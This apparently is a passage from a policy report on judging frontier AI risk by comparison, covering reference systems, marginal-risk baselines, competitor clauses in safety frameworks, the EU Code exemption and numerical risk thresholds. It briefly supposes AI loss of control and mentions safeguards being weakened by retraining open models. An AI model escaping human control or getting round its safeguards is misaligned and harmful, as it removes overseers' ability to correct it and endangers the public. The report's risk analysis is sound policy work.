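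Koopman (2024) suspects that some shifting has already happened, because 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by the San Francisco fire department were in the Tenderloin, a poor district. It is hard to tell whether 11 is too many without knowing how many robotaxi trips and emergency calls took place there. More reassuringly, Kusano and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 types of crash, and crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 92%. But sorting crashes by type does not show whether the victims were poor or disabled, and a small group could face a higher risk that there is too little data to detect.

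Even with a good reference system, someone has to decide which gains may offset which losses. STRMTG made two such decisions for trams. If the only rule is that automated cars must be safer than humans, all of these decisions still have to be made.

### Medical devices without a comparator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regularly receives devices that resemble nothing on the market. Its main route for moderate-risk devices, called 510(k), depends on comparison. The manufacturer must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the new device must raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and must be at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

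If there is no predicate, the law automatically puts the device in class III, the highest risk class. For a low- or moderate-risk device, the manufacturer can then ask the FDA, through a De Novo request, to create a new category in a lower class. It must show that the controls for that class, such as specified tests and labelling, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, later manufacturers can use the device as a predicate. Higher-risk devices generally need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials of the device itself.

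An unfamiliar device therefore starts under the strictest rules until its manufacturer produces evidence that justifies relaxing them. No US federal law applies a similar default to unfamiliar frontier models. De Novo would also be difficult to copy for the worst AI hazards, because nobody can run a trial of whether a model's users will attempt mass murder the way a manufacturer can test a new heart monitor on volunteers.

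The 510(k) route also shows how small increases in risk can accumulate over repeated comparisons. A manufacturer may choose a predicate that itself reached the market by comparison with an older device, and so on back to devices sold before the law changed in 1976. Suppose each new device is 5% riskier than its predicate, a difference too small for reviewers to notice. After fifteen steps, the risk has roughly doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08).

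*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain back from DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves in a metal cup. The FDA had cleared the device without requiring a clinical trial. The chain goes back more than five decades through dozens of devices, including early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many failed. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after about 93,000 patients had received one. Roughly one in eight needed another operation within five years.

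The researchers chose this single case because the device had failed, so it does not show how often chains go wrong. In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee recommended replacing the 510(k) route because it does not generally assess safety directly. However, the committee did not claim that devices cleared this way were generally unsafe.

The railway conditions would have blocked part of this chain, because an abandoned hip design has not proven acceptably safe in use and would probably not qualify for approval today. US law is more permissive, because a manufacturer's voluntary recall does not by itself stop a device from serving as a predicate. The FDA ended the chain for metal-on-metal hips in 2016 by requiring premarket approval for them. But the railway conditions would not stop a slow drift in which every device along the way has an acceptable record. To prevent that, a regulator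 would have to compare each new device with a fixed early reference as well as with the latest one.

### A frontier model against the four conditions

Suppose the developer with the worrying biology results looks for a reference system. The usual candidates are a search engine, a human expert and the developer's own earlier model.

The earlier model fails the condition on proven use because it has typically been in service for only months, whereas STRMTG would ask for two years. Developers often replace a model before then. A short period without a catastrophe is also weak evidence about the risk of a rare one. Search engines and experts have much longer records, though neither fully meets the condition. No regulator approved search engines, so nobody can say whether they would "still qualify". Experts' good record comes mostly from people whom universities and employers have vetted, and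 vetting can fail. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

The search engine is not a comparable reference system because its functions differ from those of a frontier model. It finds documents that other people have written, and the user has to understand them. A frontier model can adapt a protocol to the user's equipment, work out why an experiment failed and, with the right tools, carry out some of the steps. An expert does similar work, so the expert is a good match for the advice itself. The earlier model has nearly the same interfaces as the new one, but its functions also differ if it lacks the ability that causes concern. It could still be a fair reference for hazards that the new ability does not affect, provided it had a long enough record.

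The human expert is not a suitable reference system because the operational conditions differ too much. An expert advises a few people, usually knows who they are, may become suspicious of a strange request, and can go to prison for helping a murderer. A model answers millions of strangers, and a trick that gets past its safeguards in one conversation may work in all of them, much as one software fault can affect every robotaxi in a fleet. The search engine is closer, since it also serves many anonymous users. The earlier model's operational conditions can also match, as long as the developer offers the new model in the same way. They no longer match if, for example, people can download the new model but the old one ran only on the developer's servers.

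For trains, environmental conditions include heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference. The nearest equivalent for a model is probably the world in which people use it, including what attackers already know, which other tools they have and how good the defences are. These conditions change quickly. Most of the record for search engines dates from before users had AI models to explain the results, and even for last year's model, users had shared fewer ways around its safeguards. None of the three candidates clearly meets this condition, though the earlier model comes closest if little time has passed.

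A developer might combine references, comparing the quality of a model's advice with an expert's and its reach with a search engine's. STRMTG allows different references for different parts of a system, but warns that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole and that the points where they meet need particular attention. Society tolerates experts who could help with a weapon partly because they are few and can refuse, and search engines partly because they leave the difficult work to the user. Here the danger comes from the combination, because a model that gives expert help to anyone who asks has neither limitation.

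## Marginal risk and comparison between AI models

Frontier AI developers often compare their models with other systems, but rarely under conditions as strict as those for railways. They usually look at marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline. If the yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack is 1% without a model and 1.2% with it, the model's marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points and the absolute risk is 1.2%.

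Marginal risk, unlike risk relative to a reference system, can be measured against a baseline that people have not accepted. A model can therefore have a tiny marginal risk even when the existing situation is already intolerable. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

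### The choice of baseline

Developers mostly choose among four baselines: a world without modern AI, the tools people can already use, the developer's own previous model, and competitors' models. The choice can determine whether a model's added risk is judged acceptable. Suppose the developer with the biology results tests what share of novices can finish a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory protocol. With the new model, 45% finish. The developer allows a model to raise this share by at most 12 percentage points over the baseline.

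| Baseline | Novices who finish | Added by the new model | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and search engines before modern AI | 20% | 25 points | No |
| Today's public tools, without AI chat models | 30% | 15 points | No |
| The developer's previous model | 35% | 10 points | Yes |
| A competitor's best model | 44% | 1 point | Yes |

The model and its test result are the same in every row. So if a criterion limits marginal risk without naming the baseline, the developer can pick a baseline after the tests and thereby decide whether the model passes.

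*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) reviews developers' safety policies. It finds that developers are inconsistent in specifying whether they measure marginal risk against a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, or a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that even a baseline with current AI systems is ambiguous, because it may or may not include the company's own.

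They also want developers to state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so a percentage alone is a poor measure of the harm.

Researchers who quantify AI risk tend to use the pre-AI baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers scenarios ranging from phishing to ransomware attacks on small firms. It estimates the risk first if attackers make no significant use of AI, then if every attacker uses AI fully. The difference is the risk added by AI as a whole, so a developer could not attribute all of it to one release.

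Some hazards have no counterpart in a world without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes this about loss of control, since no language model can escape human control in a world without language models. For these hazards, the marginal risk relative to a world without AI equals the total risk.

### Where the idea came from

Marginal risk became prominent in AI policy through a debate about open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. Critics pointed out that such models could help criminals. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied that the useful question was how much they help beyond what criminals already have. As *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it, their method has six steps:

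1. Specify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Analyse the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An evaluator applying the method to a phishing email would check whether the model writes a better one than the scammer's existing template, and whether spam filters would catch it anyway. Earlier work often covered only some of the steps, which Kapoor and colleagues think explains part of the disagreement about misuse.

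*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) concluded that research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models, including for cyberattacks and bioweapons. The added risk could therefore be small or large, so the finding is not evidence that open models are safe. It concerned the models and research of early 2024, but the shortage of evidence seems to have continued. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models.

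Comparing two systems can also be easier than measuring the absolute risk of either. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) considers organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. Often nobody knows the true error rate of either, because outcomes arrive late, cost too much to check or never become known. The organisation may still be able to tell whether the new system is worse than the old one. Williams and colleagues likewise think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure and easier to estimate than absolute risk, but they worry about using competitors' models as the baseline.

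### "They could get it elsewhere"

A developer that points to a competitor's model is making roughly this argument:

1. People who want to do harm can already get equally good help from another model.
2. If this developer withheld its model or kept strict safeguards on it, those people would use the other model.
3. The harm does not grow when more models offer the same help.
4. The other model will stay available.
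5. So withholding this model would prevent little harm.
6. A release that adds little harm is acceptable if it brings benefits.

A company cannot easily check the claim that equally good help already exists. Developers struggle to measure what even their own models can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards while it was still working out whether the model needed them. Williams and colleagues point out that a company assessing a competitor's model may have to rely on public claims that are incomplete or exaggerated. It also cannot see all of the competitor's safeguards, and may wrongly conclude that they are weaker than its own. Both errors make the company more likely to loosen its own safeguards, as does commercial pressure on the people making the judgement.

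Attackers would also have to know about the other model and find it easy to switch. Suppose 100 people would misuse a model if they could, but only 70 know of a competitor's poorly protected model. If a better-known company then drops its safeguards, the other 30 get help they would not otherwise have had. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, though running a downloaded model takes more computing equipment and skill than opening a website.

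The least plausible assumption behind marginal risk comparisons is that total harm stays constant as more models are deployed. An attacker might use one model for the part of a task it does best and another for the rest. Accidents, such as dangerous health advice, grow with the number of people exposed, whatever other companies do. Risks from loss of control could add up almost exactly. If one model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a second has an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1.99%, so the first model's existence is no reason to discount the risk from the second.

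The argument also depends on the competitor's model staying the same. If the model runs only on the competitor's servers, the competitor might later repair its safeguards. But if a second company has loosened its own safeguards in the meantime, the competitor can cite that company's model as a reason not to make the repair. An openly downloadable model is a more stable baseline because nobody can recall every copy, but its effects at release do not show how much harm will follow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, to illustrate how people can weaken a model's protections by training it further after release, and proposes specifying in advance which changes trigger a new evaluation.

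Finally, someone could accept that withholding the model would prevent little harm and still deny that releasing it is acceptable. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* compares AI developers to a laboratory that does risky experiments on viruses and has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory's risk over a year is about 11% (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114), however careless other laboratories are. The comparison only partly fits misuse, because a person who is denied one model can sometimes use another instead, whereas preventing an accident at one laboratory doesn't cause one elsewhere.

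A commenter on the post describes a case with three developers in which the total risk of catastrophe is 89.28% and the third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points. The third adds so little because the others would probably have caused the catastrophe anyway. If the developers are alike, each can truthfully claim the same small share. The three shares add up to 8.64 points, so no developer counts the remaining 80.64 points as its own.

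Some courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure there, but in some jurisdictions all five operators would be liable.

The argument works best in a narrow set of cases, where the concern is deliberate misuse by informed people and the new model is no better at the dangerous task than one anybody can already download. It works badly for accidents and loss of control. The developer with the biology results could use the argument only if the other model matched its own, but in the table above even the competitor's best model falls slightly short.

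### Clauses about competitors

Several companies have included a version of this argument in their safety frameworks, which set out when they will add safeguards or stop. Williams and colleagues found such clauses, explicit or implied, in at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025. The wording below is from 2025; companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

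Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. A revision in October 2024 broadened this exception. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

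OpenAI added such a clause to its framework in April 2025, with more conditions than the others. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, and must judge that its own adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

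The last condition can allow a company to weaken its safeguards considerably. If a competitor's safeguards stop half of all dangerous requests, a company whose safeguards stop 99% could let that fall to 51% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and the framework gives no number for a "meaningful" increase.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of the protocols depended partly on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that condition in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision, under which it may adjust the recommended security level if a model lacks "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the September version a lower score because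 it allows comparisons with competitors to justify deployment. No company in that evaluation scored above 25% on stating its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders can verify.

Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies each release a model that is sufficient for an attack, neither model is critical, because the attack could still occur with the other one. Microsoft considers what a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon looks for "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

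Defenders of these clauses can reasonably argue that a company does little for the public by keeping strict safeguards alone, and may lose customers to a less careful competitor. But if many companies have such clauses, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, and a single defection could suddenly loosen safeguards across the industry. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung foresaw a worse variant, in which companies also count systems they only expect competitors to release. Each company could then act recklessly partly because it predicts that the others will.

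### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

The EU Code lets a signatory skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Each comparison covers one systemic risk, so a model might qualify on cyber attack risk but not on biological weapons risk.

Under the appendix by Samwald and colleagues, a safe reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report that the AI Office has received. Second, the signatory must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The signatory is presumed to know this about its own models, but for anyone else's it needs everything required to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's weights. Third, there must be no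 other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risk is unacceptable.

The signatory then has to show that the new model is similar enough:

- it foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- it knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to expect such an increase.

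It must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

If a model qualifies for the exemption for a given risk, the signatory need not arrange independent external evaluations of that risk before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report and need not publish a summary of it. The signatory must still decide whether the risks are acceptable and justify its use of the exemption to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the duties it skipped.

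The railway conditions are stricter about the reference system, which must have a proven record and still qualify for approval today. The EU Code requires no period of service. It accepts any model that was on sale before a certain date, unless there are reasonable grounds to doubt its safety, and a newer one on the developer's own assessment. But railway companies gain more from a successful comparison, because it makes the risk acceptable without further analysis, while under the EU Code it only reduces the checking.

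The requirements for similarity are closer. Both schemes cover what the system does and how it connects to other things. The railway rules also name operational and environmental conditions, whereas the EU Code covers these indirectly, through the ways the harm could come about. A signatory to the Code that considers only the model could therefore miss a change in the world, such as a new tool that makes an old model's advice more useful.

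The demand for information makes it very hard to use a competitor's closed model as the reference, which removes much of the guesswork in the competitor clauses. For security, the EU Code accepts a cruder comparison and exempts a model from the commitment to protect it from theft if it is less capable than at least one openly downloadable model. This makes sense if a thief could download something better for free, although a model that is less capable overall may not be less capable at every dangerous task. Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether the EU Code and the AI Act also let companies compare themselves with competitors when choosing safety measures.

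The developer with the biology results could not use the exemption for biological risk if its previous model were the reference, because the new model scores well above the old one on the relevant ability. The new model might still qualify for the exemption for harmful manipulation if it is no more persuasive than the old one.

### How small steps accumulate

All of these comparisons can drift if the baseline moves with each release, as happened with chains of medical devices. Suppose each new model is allowed to add up to 10% to the risk that developers last accepted. The risk could then reach about 3.1 times its original level after twelve releases (1.1¹² ≈ 3.14) and almost ten times after twenty-four.

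If four companies each release three models a year, and each treats the latest model from any of them as its baseline, the twelve releases triple the risk within a year. This assumes that every release adds as much risk as the test allows and that society's defences do not improve. Risk could grow more slowly or even fall, but a test that compares each model only with the one before it would not show which was happening.

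*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk, especially if developers judge each open-weight release against the previous one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this pattern "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

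The EU Code may allow small gains in ability to build up slowly over a long chain of models. A model that has been through the full assessment can serve as a safe reference, and the appendix lets signatories disregard minor gains in ability. The gains could accumulate if a "similarly safe" model could become the next reference. One reading of the appendix prevents this, because such a model has skipped the external evaluations and so has arguably not completed the full assessment. The text is unclear on this point, but the AI Office could settle it by requiring signatories to compare every model in a chain with the first one.

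### Fixed baselines and ceilings

With a fixed baseline, if every release had to stay within 10% of the original risk, the twelfth would face the same limit as the first. Developers would still only need to compare each release with the baseline, not estimate its absolute risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it compared its models' risk before safeguards with a baseline fixed in 2023. It did not fix the safeguards themselves, since its competitor clause still allowed it to lower them.

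The Forum describes several problems with keeping an old baseline. A company that does so may fall behind competitors that do not, and may be unable to continue without an industry-wide standard. Threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a 2023 baseline gradually stops matching the conditions in which people will use the model. The baseline also becomes harder to measure. To test how novices perform without AI, researchers now have to recruit people who have not already learned from a chatbot and keep them from seeing AI answers in search engines.

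A fixed baseline also does not show that the original risk was acceptable. For that, a regulator or the industry would need an absolute ceiling on the total risk, alongside the limit on each release. Suppose the ceiling is twice the original risk. Seven releases that each raise the risk by 10% bring the total to 1.95 times the original, and an eighth would exceed the ceiling. The eighth developer would have to stop even though its model adds no more in percentage terms than the others, and it could fairly complain that earlier developers had used up the allowance. Whoever sets the ceiling could divide the allowance in advance or require earlier developers to tighten their safeguards, but tighter safeguards would come too late for models that people have already downloaded. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers prepare to reduce the aggregate risk before it becomes unacceptably high.

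No company can enforce such a ceiling alone, because most of the total risk comes from models it does not control. Someone also has to choose the ceiling, and applying it requires an estimate of absolute risk, which developers could avoid making when they assessed only marginal risk.

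## Numerical limits on risk and how they were derived

A ceiling on the total risk from AI would be a risk threshold, a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm. Other industries have used such limits for decades. Most regulators set them by starting with a risk people already lived with and allowing a new technology a fraction of it.

### One in a billion per flight hour

The best-known limit comes from aviation. It says that each "catastrophic failure condition", a failure or combination of failures that could destroy an airliner, should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces the figure to the British authority that certified Concorde in the 1960s. The authority reasoned as follows:

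1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them resulted from hazards in the aircraft's systems, so a new design should have fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours.
3. Analysing every hazard to check this total was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions.
4. An equal share of the total for each condition came to one in a billion per flight hour.

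Only the first step uses an accident rate. The 10% was a rough estimate, and the 100 was an assumption that made the work manageable. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, their total risk would be three times what the authority intended. The FAA says its figures "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations", and it keeps them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. Decades of experience now support the limit more than the original arithmetic does, but a new limit for AI would have only arithmetic to support it.

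Engineers also apply the limit only to "statistically controllable" hazards. Designers may not let any single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A calculated rate below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. For some cabin safety equipment used in evacuations, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of a probability calculation, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to work out the probability.

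The European Commission uses the same figure in its railway regulation. If the failure of a function could directly cause a catastrophic accident, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure occurs at most once per billion operating hours. For accidents that typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the figure is once per 10 million hours. These targets apply to electrical, electronic and programmable systems. The Commission forbids using them for purely mechanical systems or as an overall target for a country's railway.

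The proposer must also use quality processes to control "systematic" failures, which recur whenever a particular combination of inputs or conditions occurs. A relay wears out more or less at random, so engineers can count failures and calculate a rate, whereas a software bug appears every time someone supplies the input that triggers it. The worrying failures of a frontier AI model are mostly like the bug, so a failure rate measured among ordinary users would poorly predict how often attackers succeed.

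### The UK limits on individual risk

Britain's limits on individual risk began with a dispute over a nuclear power station. In his 1986 report on the Sizewell B inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power. He wanted public opinion to underlie the evaluation of risk and thought the public had too little information to form one. The limits later spread well beyond nuclear power, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, sets them out as follows:

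| Yearly risk of death to one person | HSE's judgement |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable for workers, with few exceptions |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them for society's benefit |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable for both |

A risk between the upper and lower limits is tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

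According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk in the most dangerous occupations, such as mining, demolition and deep-sea fishing. HSE then made the limit for the public ten times stricter. It justifies the lowest figure, 1 in a million, by comparing it with a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. An extra 1 in a million would raise that risk from 1% to 1.0001%.

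HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. A risk that is low on average may still need action. Gas in the home killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain in the late 1990s, which is broadly acceptable by HSE's own figure. HSE still enforced the rules firmly because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, many of them young, at greater risk.

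### Other fractions of a background risk

German railway engineers developed the principle of minimum endogenous mortality, which the European railway standard EN 50126 describes. "Endogenous" deaths are, roughly, those from disease and other internal causes. They are rarest among children aged about 5 to 15, at around 1 in 5,000 a year in the standard's figures. Under the principle, a new technical system may add at most a twentieth of this, or 1 in 100,000 a year. The usual justification for this fraction is that a person may be exposed to up to twenty technical systems at once, so all of them together would at most double a child's risk. In western Europe, children of that age now die at about half the standard's rate or less, so recalculating the limit today would make it stricter.

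In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals with a much smaller fraction. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from other accidents, and a plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the nearby population's risk of dying of cancer from other causes. Americans' risk of accidental death is very roughly 1 in 2,000 a year, so the first goal allows an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. Many industry commenters had argued for 1%, which would have allowed ten times as much risk. The goals were not regulations, but they influenced how the agency judged whether existing plants needed new safety measures.

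EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. The limit is based on current accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars, and manufacturers can use other measures if they show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport. The limit seems fairly demanding, since the US rate of one death per 74 million miles is about four deaths per 10 million hours at an average of 30 miles per hour.

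### A reference risk without a reference system

Most of these limits have the same structure, although they look very different. A regulator finds a background risk, chooses the share of it that a new source may add or match, and multiplies the two.

| Limit | Background risk | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft failure condition | One severe accident per million flight hours | A tenth for systems, then a hundredth of that for each condition | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
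| UK workers | Death rate in the most dangerous jobs | All of it | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Death rate of older children | A twentieth | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| US nuclear, prompt deaths | Deaths from other accidents | A thousandth | About 1 in 2 million a year |

This structure is useful for a novel technology because it requires a reference risk but no reference system. The NRC needed to know how often Americans died in accidents, which it could learn from public records. A regulator could likewise set a limit for frontier AI even though no similar system has a long safety record.

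But the share ranges from a thousandth of the background risk to all of it, and accident statistics cannot determine which share is right. Regulators set smaller shares where people bear a risk without choosing it. This is an ethical judgement, which a later section examines.

If a regulator set the limit for AI as a share of the background risk from all other catastrophes, a rising danger of nuclear war would allow AI to add more risk. Minimum endogenous mortality mostly avoids this problem by using a death rate that has fallen for generations.

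### As low as reasonably practicable

A limit alone gives a company no reason to reduce a risk that is already below it, even if a further reduction would cost almost nothing. British law deals with this through ALARP, which requires a company to keep reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable".

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the Court of Appeal's definition, under which the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner can omit the safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. A measure is therefore still compulsory if the sacrifice only slightly outweighs the risk.

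HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. Engineers estimate the probability of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE values each prevented death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, so eliminating the risk of these deaths is worth 20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £6,684. Including the injuries raises the benefit to £9,283.

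The company then multiplies this by a "disproportion factor", which builds in a preference for safety. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here, so it might be reasonable to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. A company would have to justify using a smaller factor. HSE expects a larger factor for a greater risk, though its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, acknowledged that it was "still unclear" how the factor should rise with the risk.

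HSE also bars companies from using the calculation to justify an intolerable risk, or to avoid recognised good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. What a company can afford is irrelevant, so a start-up has the same duty as a rich competitor.

The same calculation gives very unstable answers for frontier AI. Suppose the developer with the worrying biology results is considering a new safeguard, and the catastrophe it fears would kill 10 million people. At HSE's 2003 value, preventing those deaths with certainty would be worth about £13 trillion. If the safeguard lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 1 in a million, its benefit is about £13 million, and with a factor of 10 the developer should be willing to spend about £130 million. If it lowers the probability by 1 in 10,000, the developer should be willing to spend about £13 billion. HSE warns that inputs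 for industrial accidents can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, but these two estimates differ by a factor of 100, and a reasonable expert might make either one.

The value of a prevented death is also doubtful at this scale, because it is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, such as £10 for a reduction of 1 in 100,000. Nobody derived it by asking what preventing 10 million deaths at once is worth.

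ALARP can still help when nobody can do the calculation. Under HSE's withdrawn guidance, the duty comes down to asking the company what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it has not done it. The answers need not contain numbers. If the developer could check the identities of customers who ask advanced biology questions at very little cost, it would struggle to explain why it had not done so, whatever the probability of an attack. For expensive measures, such as withholding the model for a year, the answer does depend on that probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also reports complaints from other industries that ALARP is vague, makes people harmfully risk-averse and stifles innovation.

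### Accidents that kill many people at once

Limits on individual risk are poor protection against a global catastrophe. If a technology has a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, each person's yearly risk is also 1 in a million, which is HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk. At HSE's limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of human extinction would be about 1% per century.

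Regulators therefore have separate limits for societal risk, the risk of accidents that harm many people at once. They often write them as

F(N) = C / N^a

where F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. C sets how strict the limit is overall, and a sets how much rarer the larger accidents must be. If a = 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. If a = 2, they must be a hundred times as rare, so the limit allows fewer expected deaths from large accidents than from small ones.

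One widely used fixed point in the UK is HSE's proposal that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived beside several large oil and gas installations. HSE studied the risk there, Parliament discussed it, and ministers judged it only just tolerable after improvements. HSE guidance, since withdrawn, extended the limit to other numbers of deaths by assuming that a = 1.

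With a = 1, C is 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01. With a = 2, it is 50² × 1/5,000 = 0.5. The line can then be extended to accidents of any size:

| Deaths | Yearly limit if a = 1 | Yearly limit if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion (5 in 10 trillion) |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | About 1 in 10²⁰ |

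There are good reasons to doubt the lower rows, most obviously that the figure for a million deaths varies by a factor of 20,000 depending on a, and the evidence does not settle a. The Netherlands used a = 2 in its guideline for hazardous sites, which allowed an accident killing 10 or more people once in 100,000 years. At 50 deaths that guideline is 500 times as strict as the British figure, so the two countries disagreed widely even about accidents of a familiar size. In its withdrawn guidance, HSE reported that research had questioned building an extra aversion to large accidents into the formula, and HSE preferred to use expected deaths.

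HSE also warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A limit that may not carry over from chemical plants to dams is a very weak guide to engineered pandemics. After a disaster that kills 50 people, the rest of the country can treat the injured, compensate the families and change the rules. A disaster that kills a billion might leave nobody able to do any of this, and extinction certainly would. HSE believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable, "however small the likelihood", because the consequences are too extreme, which means that no point on the line would be low enough for them.

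The British figure covers one industrial site, so a country with 1,000 sites exactly at the limit would expect an accident of this size about once every five years. Someone applying it to AI would have to decide whether a "site" is one model, one company or the whole industry.

Even within their proper range, these lines can produce strange results, as Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in a 1997 paper in *Risk Analysis*. For example, a plant whose only hazard is an explosion that would kill exactly 50 people, with a probability of 1 in 4,000 a year, fails the British test, although it causes only 0.0125 expected deaths a year. A second plant whose risk is exactly on the line for every accident size from 1 to 1,000 deaths passes, although its expected deaths are about six times as high.

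### Dividing a total

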